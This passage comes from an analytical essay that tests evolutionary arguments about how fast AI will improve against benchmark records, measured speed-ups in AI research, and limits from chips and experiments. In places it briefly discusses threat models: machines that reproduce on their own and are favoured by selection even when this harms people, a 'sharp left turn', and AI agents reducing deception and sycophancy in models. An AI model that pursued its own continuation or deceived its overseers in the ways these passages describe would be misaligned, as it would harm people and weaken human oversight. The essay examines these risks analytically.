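| Kimura, or MacKay without recombination | 1 | 240,000 | 0.004% |
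| Hledík and colleagues, with *N* = 10,000, *k* = 2 and *C* = 0.03 | 600 | 144 million | 2.4% |
| MacKay with recombination | about 31,000 | no limit below the whole genome | 100% |

On Haldane's figures, the same period allows about 800 replacements. The rows use somewhat different measures of information, since MacKay counts good bits and Hledík and colleagues count changes in probability. They think their example is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong or changed direction.

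Comparing the genomes suggests a lower figure. The first full comparison, in 2005, found about 35 million single-letter differences between humans and chimpanzees. About half of those changes happened on the human line, so even if selection had favored every one, they would hold only about 35 million bits, at two bits each. Inserted and deleted stretches of DNA would add some, but chance probably accounts for most of the single-letter changes. The low-end figure of 240,000 bits is 30 kilobytes, or about 5,000 words of plain text, and it has to cover changes to the teeth, gut and immune system as well as the brain.

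Worden infers that human brains contain little new design and mostly have more of the circuits found in other primates. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that relatively few genetic changes separate humans from chimpanzees. But counting genetic changes leaves out everything people learned, so it cannot show how much those changes would have achieved without culture.

### What gradient descent does differently

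Natural selection acts on whole animals. If a rabbit dies young, its death doesn't show which of its genes was at fault, and only a pattern over many rabbits can separate the good variants from the bad. Gradient descent, by contrast, measures each parameter's effect on the error separately. To get the same information by trial and error, a programmer would have to change one parameter, measure the error, change it back and go on to the next. A single step for GPT-3 would take 175 billion trials. Backpropagation, the standard method of calculating the gradient, calculates all these effects with roughly as much computation as running the network three times.

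Selection is less wasteful than this comparison suggests, since a population tests many variants at once. It can also change traits that have no gradient, such as the number of limbs, whereas gradient descent normally adjusts a network whose layout engineers have already fixed. Gradient descent also can only reduce the error that someone chose to measure.

Training also draws on far more information than selection does. GPT-3 learned to predict about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of about 50,000. Each token can supply at most 16 bits, so the total is under 5 trillion bits, or about 800 times what the human genome can hold. The true figure is much lower because text is partly predictable, but it is still far more than selection can have stored since the chimpanzee split. In this respect, training looks much more like a lifetime of learning than evolution.

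AI training differs from both in another respect. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, points out that a network trained on one task and then another tends to lose its ability to do the first, because gradient descent reduces only the error on the new material. A person who learns to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen still knows how to cook at home. Developers can prevent the loss by mixing old examples into the new training, although Erden thinks this will become impractical as the examples accumulate. So far, it has mainly made training more expensive rather than prevented it.

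### Why parameters are not genes

GPT-3 has 58 times as many parameters as the human genome has letters. But if the human cortex has 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons), it has about 570 times as many synapses as GPT-3 has parameters. A forecaster could use the first figure to argue that AI passed humans in 2020, or the second to argue that it had barely started.

Neither argument works, because these counts measure how much information could be stored, not how much is. According to Hledík and colleagues, selection has a detectable effect on less than 15% of the human genome, and even there several different sequences would often do the same job. Erden explains that developers give networks many more parameters than the task needs because the extra ones help gradient descent avoid getting stuck. Counting synapses has the same problem, since 100 trillion synapses in a perfectly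 regular grid would store nothing, as Byrnes notes in a correction to his post.

Genomes and parameters also do different jobs. A genome takes up less than a gigabyte, so it can hold at most a tiny part of what an adult knows. It mainly guides the growth of a body and a brain that can learn. Parameters hold the results of learning, as synapses do. The closest thing to a genome in AI is the code that sets up the network and its training, but this comparison is loose because a genome also builds the hardware.

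### Differences that change the speed

AI development also differs from evolution in how improvements arise and spread.

| | In evolution | In AI development | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Each animal has to grow and learn afresh | Anyone with the file can copy a trained system exactly | Faster, because one success is available everywhere at once |
| Direct editing | Selection can only favour some existing variants over others | Developers can change code or retrain part of a system | Faster, though nobody can read most parameters well enough to edit them by hand |
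| Designed variation | Mutations arise without regard to what would help | Engineers try changes they expect to work | Faster per trial, with a risk of long delays if everyone overlooks the same idea |
| Transfer between systems | Animals rarely acquire genes from other species | Developers borrow methods, data and sometimes whole models | Faster overall, but harder for one system to stay ahead |
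| Cost of a trial | Nature tries millions of variants side by side | A large training run can take months and cost a fortune | Slower |

Progress can become faster without becoming more sudden. Transfer between systems speeds up the field as a whole but tends to smooth out jumps, since rivals can copy whatever caused them. Designed variation could make progress more sudden, because an idea that engineers have overlooked for years may bring a large gain when someone tries it.

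Most of these advantages are also old. Programmers have copied, edited and borrowed software for decades, so the present pace of AI already reflects them. They help explain why AI has developed faster than animals did, but they give no reason to expect it to speed up further unless something in the table changes. The most likely change is in designed variation, if AI systems take over the designing and do it faster or better than people.

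### Can anyone opt out of evolution?

Some critics think this comparison rests on a misunderstanding of evolution. Programmers can use gradient descent instead of a genetic algorithm, but they can't switch off natural selection outside the computer. It acts on anything that affects how many copies of itself exist. On this view, that includes chips, data centres and factories as well as programs, and learning inside an AI only gives selection more variants to act on. Machines can send copies around the world in seconds, so we can't judge the speed of this selection from the slow pace of biological evolution. The critics worry that selection would gradually favour whatever keeps the machines going, even if it harms people.

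They are right that better training methods do not end selection, but the arithmetic that limits selection in animals also applies to machines. Suppose eight chip designs compete every two years and the market keeps one. Selection then supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits every two years, while the engineers behind each design make many thousands of decisions. As long as people design the hardware and decide how much of it to build, selection can add only a little. It could add much more among small programs that copy themselves every minute, or among factories that run and rebuild themselves without people. The objection is therefore a reason to watch for systems that reproduce on their own, but it provides little evidence about how quickly AI will improve before such systems exist.

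### Which claims about speed survive

The pace of evolution in years is no evidence about the pace of AI, because the two searches find and keep improvements too differently. For the same reason, the growth rate of hominid brains doesn't apply to training runs.

The claim that a small change in design can have enormous effects holds up better, because it does not depend on how the search works. The human genome differs from that of the ancestor we share with chimpanzees by at most some tens of millions of bits, and perhaps far fewer. Similarly small changes to an AI's code might matter as much. But the genetic changes in humans had their effect through culture, over hundreds of thousands of years, so they do not show that a small change to an AI would take effect quickly.

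A slow search could also produce a much faster learner, as evolution did once. Whether AI training is likely to do the same depends on how well models learn after training. To measure this, researchers could give a model material created after its training, such as the grammar of an invented language, and let it study the material with its parameters fixed. They could then teach the same material to a second copy by gradient descent and compare how much each copy improved for the same amount of computation.

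If learning during use improved relative to gradient descent with each new model, and the gains carried over into later tasks, the comparison with evolution would become stronger and a sharp left turn more plausible. If gradient descent stayed ahead, training would be better compared to learning over a single lifetime. Forecasters would then do better to study how often engineers find better learning algorithms and how much each one reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of ability.

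## Does AI progress so far match any of the evolutionary patterns?

Engineers made one such improvement in 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. AI has advanced faster since then. Forecasters can test the evolutionary arguments against this record, because each position predicts a different pattern of progress.

| Position | What the record should show |
|---|---|
| A threshold (Yudkowsky and Soares) | A modest change that suddenly raises ability in many fields at once |
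| Steady gains (Christiano) | Systems that people pay for while they are still weak, and that improve step by step |
| Growth through groups (Evans and colleagues, Hanson) | Large gains from teamwork, and advances that soon spread to rivals |
| Physical limits (Thorstad) | Progress that depends on the supply of chips, energy and experiments |

### A small jump and a faster climb

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI finds that the record score rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning and has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models. The second trend begins in September 2024 about 5 points above the first, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

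In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The trend predicted a score of 168 by then, with a 90% chance of it falling between 164 and 174. Fable 5.2 was therefore about five months ahead of the trend, but if the trend still held, about one new record in twenty would be at least that far above it.

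Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight possible curves, including a straight line and one that reaches infinity on a definite date. It fits each curve to early results and checks how well the curve predicts later ones. On three of four measures, the best fit was two straight lines with a jump between them, the second two to three times as steep as the first. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data do not rule out an explosion.

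The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. This fits Christiano's view that systems get better at what people select them for. Crossing a threshold in general ability should have sped up progress on the fourth measure too, though it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models to compare against.

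Christiano was also right about early usefulness. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 in 2020, when it could barely sustain an argument for a page. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI output on over 6,000 work tasks. The study found broad, continuous improvement and little evidence of abrupt jumps in narrow groups of tasks. It included only text tasks that language models could attempt, so the result is weak evidence about work that is still out of reach.

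None of this rules out a threshold further ahead, because the gradual growth of hominid brains gave no warning of cities either.

### Is AI history a punctuated equilibrium?

In 1972 the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed punctuated equilibrium, the theory that most species change little for millions of years and that change happens mostly in short bursts when new species form. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) claims that AI has followed this pattern, with five eras since 1943 and epochs within the current one. The turning points it identifies include the invention of the transformer (the network design behind language models) in 2017 and the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

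As numerical support, they cite an earlier analysis of the ECI, in which progress sped up in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15. But the record shows a steady climb, a small jump and then a steeper climb, with no period of stasis.

A better example is the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to name the objects in photographs. AlexNet, a neural network, got about 15% of the images wrong, and the runner-up got about 26% wrong. But this was a jump in only one skill, and researchers had already been improving neural networks for decades.

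Baciak and colleagues also propose a way to detect turning points. If *p*ᵢ is the share of use that goes to system *i*, the variety of systems in use is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Under this rule, a turning point occurs when *H* rises faster than some critical rate. That rate has not yet been set from data, and the rule would miss some of the most dramatic changes. Suppose ten systems have equal shares, so that *H* = ln 10 = 2.3, and a new one then replaces them all. *H* falls to zero, so the rule does not count this as a turning point, although the proposal is meant to explain this kind of takeover.

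Their history is a reasonable list of important inventions, but they chose the events in hindsight, and almost any technology would look punctuated if its history included only its most famous inventions. Evidence of stasis would have to come from measurements between the events, and the measurements since 2023 show no stasis.

### One set of models, two curves

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later results of up to 15.8%, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3%.

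| Model | Released in 2026 | ECI | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 155 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 158 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 162 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 41.3% |

When graphed, the ECI column climbs fairly evenly, while the last column, extended back to 2025, stays low and then rises steeply.

Much of the difference comes from how the two measures count success. The Remote Labor Index gives no credit for a project that is nearly good enough. Suppose a project has 20 steps and any bad step spoils it. An agent that gets each step right 83% of the time completes 0.83²⁰, or 2.4%, of its projects, while one that gets each step right 96% of the time completes 44%. A moderate improvement in reliability is enough to produce a rise like the one in the table.

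Some of the rise comes from changes in how the models were tested. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models better software for operating a computer, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise the work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others.

Models have improved even faster at mathematics. Anthropic's models went from under 10% to 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath within months, according to The Decoder's report on Claude Fable 5. On office work, progress depends on whether partial success counts. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The best model earned 65% of the available marks. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with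 the highest ECI scores, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

A steep curve on one test is poor evidence that AI has crossed a threshold like the one in human evolution. A smooth curve is also poor evidence of gradual change, because the effects people care about may depend on AI finishing the whole job.

### Mathematics before housework

Animals could see, move and grasp hundreds of millions of years before any of them could talk, and people have written mathematics for only a few thousand years. AI has acquired many of these abilities in the opposite order. Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could not match a one-year-old at perception and movement.

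He explained this by evolution. Natural selection has refined sensing and movement for so long that they feel effortless, although they need an enormous amount of processing. Abstract thought evolved recently and people do it badly, so machines can match people at it more easily.

AI progress only roughly fits the pattern that older skills are harder for machines. Programs matched people at naming objects in photographs, a very old kind of skill, years before they could write a decent essay. A shortage of data could instead explain why robots lag at physical tasks, since people have recorded trillions of words and pictures but have never recorded the forces in their fingers as they fold a shirt. If data is the obstacle, robots could catch up quickly once companies collect enough of it, and the age of a skill would be a poor guide to when machines will master it.

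Robots have begun to improve. Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not seen in training, though they often made mistakes. Robotics has not yet had a rise like the one in mathematics, from under 10% to 88%.

The gap also appears in work done entirely on a computer. The Center for AI Safety finds that agents can finish some digital art or programming in minutes that would take a person hours, but that they still cannot transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game. Agents' success rate on the Center's projects does not fall as the time a human needs goes up, so task length, which METR uses to track progress in software, is a poor measure of difficulty for these projects.

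This order weakens Shulman's suggestion that human-level AI might follow soon after AI with the abilities of a mouse or a chimpanzee. AI systems were solving advanced mathematics while robots were still worse than mice at moving through a cluttered room. AI may never pass through an "artificial chimpanzee" stage, so we can't rely on that stage as a warning.

### Teams, and the spread of advances

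If AI advanced mainly through groups, teams of agents should be gaining on single agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares 180 combinations of models, tasks and kinds of team. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Teamwork also helped little, or did harm, once a single agent could solve about 45% of a task.

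That last result counts somewhat against the view that the next rise in intelligence will come from societies of agents, because better models leave less for a team to add. Results on the freelance projects were similar. The Center for AI Safety paired a worker with a critic for each of the three newer models it tested. The critic improved the work, but success rates still ranged from only 6.3% with GPT-5.5 to 15.8% with Fable 5. Teams might help more on larger jobs, which one agent could not finish in a reasonable time.

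Hanson's other expectation, that advances spread, has held up better. No developer has gained a lead over the rest like the one hominids gained over chimpanzees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each held the ECI record at some point since 2024. The Chinese company Moonshot reached a score of 157 in July 2026, a level OpenAI had first passed in March.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

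This could change if one company's AI greatly sped up that company's research. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining test results, computing, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

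The estimate is imprecise. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, break AI progress into three trends. Training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms make it go three times as far, and improvements made after the main training, such as teaching models to use tools, add roughly another factor of three:

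4.5 × 3 × 3 ≈ 40 times a year

On a logarithmic scale, computing supplies 41% of this growth and software 59%. If computing keeps to its old rate, doubling the whole requires software to improve

(2 − 0.41) / 0.59 = 2.7 times as fast

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that software progress is proportional to √(labour × computing for experiments). With the same computing for experiments, the 2.7-fold speed-up would take 2.7², or about 7 times, as much labour. Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times, then raises this to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

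Such self-reports may be unreliable. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Cotra's square root is also an assumption. If experiments matter less than she thinks, a smaller gain in labour would be enough.

AI systems can now do good research when the goal is clear. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

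In August 2024, two years before the Anthropic study, the Japanese company Sakana AI had a system that ran experiments and wrote weak papers. The two-year gap counts against Yudkowsky's prediction that excellent AI researchers would follow mediocre ones almost at once. But the comparison is incomplete, because reducing a measured failure is easier than deciding what to study. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* notes that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing.

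### Chips, energy and experiments

AI progress, as measured by the ECI, has sped up since 2023 even though growth in the supply of chips has slowed. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since. If chip supply set the pace, progress should have slowed too, so software has evidently mattered a great deal.

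That does not show that software could improve without new chips, because the total supply of computing power kept growing fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Nobody has yet seen what happens to AI research when the hardware stays fixed.

On Cotra's assumptions, experiments limit progress more as research speeds up. Going from twice the old pace to four times would require software to improve about 6 times as fast as it originally did, and labour to reach 37 times its original level, which is five times the labour needed for the first doubling. A year's growth in capacity for running agents would nearly supply that fivefold increase, even if the agents got no better. Thorstad's bottlenecks therefore increase the labour needed for further acceleration but don't prevent it, at least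 for another doubling. Lorica likewise writes that METR found no obvious obstacle over the next year.

The limits are tighter outside AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. Even a thousand copies of a brilliant chemist would have to wait for patients to finish a trial. Chip factories and power stations also take years to build, and people will have to build them if robots are clumsy with their hands.

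### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a change of mind in November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In a debate two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil expected a longer wait. Their estimates stand between two extremes:

| Source | Forecast |
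|---|---|
| Cotra | Superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds |
| Patel | AI equal to the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and to the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Erdil | 20% chance before 2029 of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert; median of 2040 for full automation |
| Survey of AI researchers | Median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task; 2116 for full automation of labour |

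The survey results that Sarma and colleagues report date from 2023, before the first reasoning models. Cotra calls her date a naive extrapolation, and it starts from a single doubling at one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says METR's findings led many people to expect earlier dates.

These dates depend little on evidence from evolution. Patel bases his mainly on how quickly AI advanced in mathematics. Cotra, whose 2020 report included the evolution anchor, now argues from measurements of AI research. Erdil is a partial exception, because he argued in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2025) that the skills evolution has refined for longest will be among the hardest to automate.

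### Observations that would separate the positions

The next few ECI records will help show whether the rate of progress has doubled. If the trend since 2024 continues, the record should reach about 184 by the end of 2027. At twice that rate, starting from Fable 5.2, it would reach about 206. A record near 184 would suggest that Fable 5.2 was a lucky outlier, or that the speed-up at Anthropic did not last.

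A jump past a threshold should improve AI's performance even in fields developers have not trained it for. If one new model suddenly became much better at running a business, judging research and learning unfamiliar games, the case for Yudkowsky and Soares's position would be much stronger. If gains continue to appear mainly where answers are easy to check, Christiano's explanation will look more plausible.

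Hanson would be wrong about the spread of advances if Moonshot's four-month lag behind the leader grew to a year or two while both had similar numbers of chips. Researchers could test the larger claim about groups by giving one agent and a team of agents the same computing budget, then repeating the comparison with each new generation of models. The claim would gain support if the team's advantage grew as its members improved.

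A company could test the physical limits by keeping one research group's computing power fixed for a year while giving it ever better AI assistants. If the group's progress kept accelerating, chips would matter less than Thorstad thinks. If it soon levelled off, a fast takeoff couldn't happen until new factories and power stations were built, and how quickly robots learn to help build them would become one of the most important things to measure.
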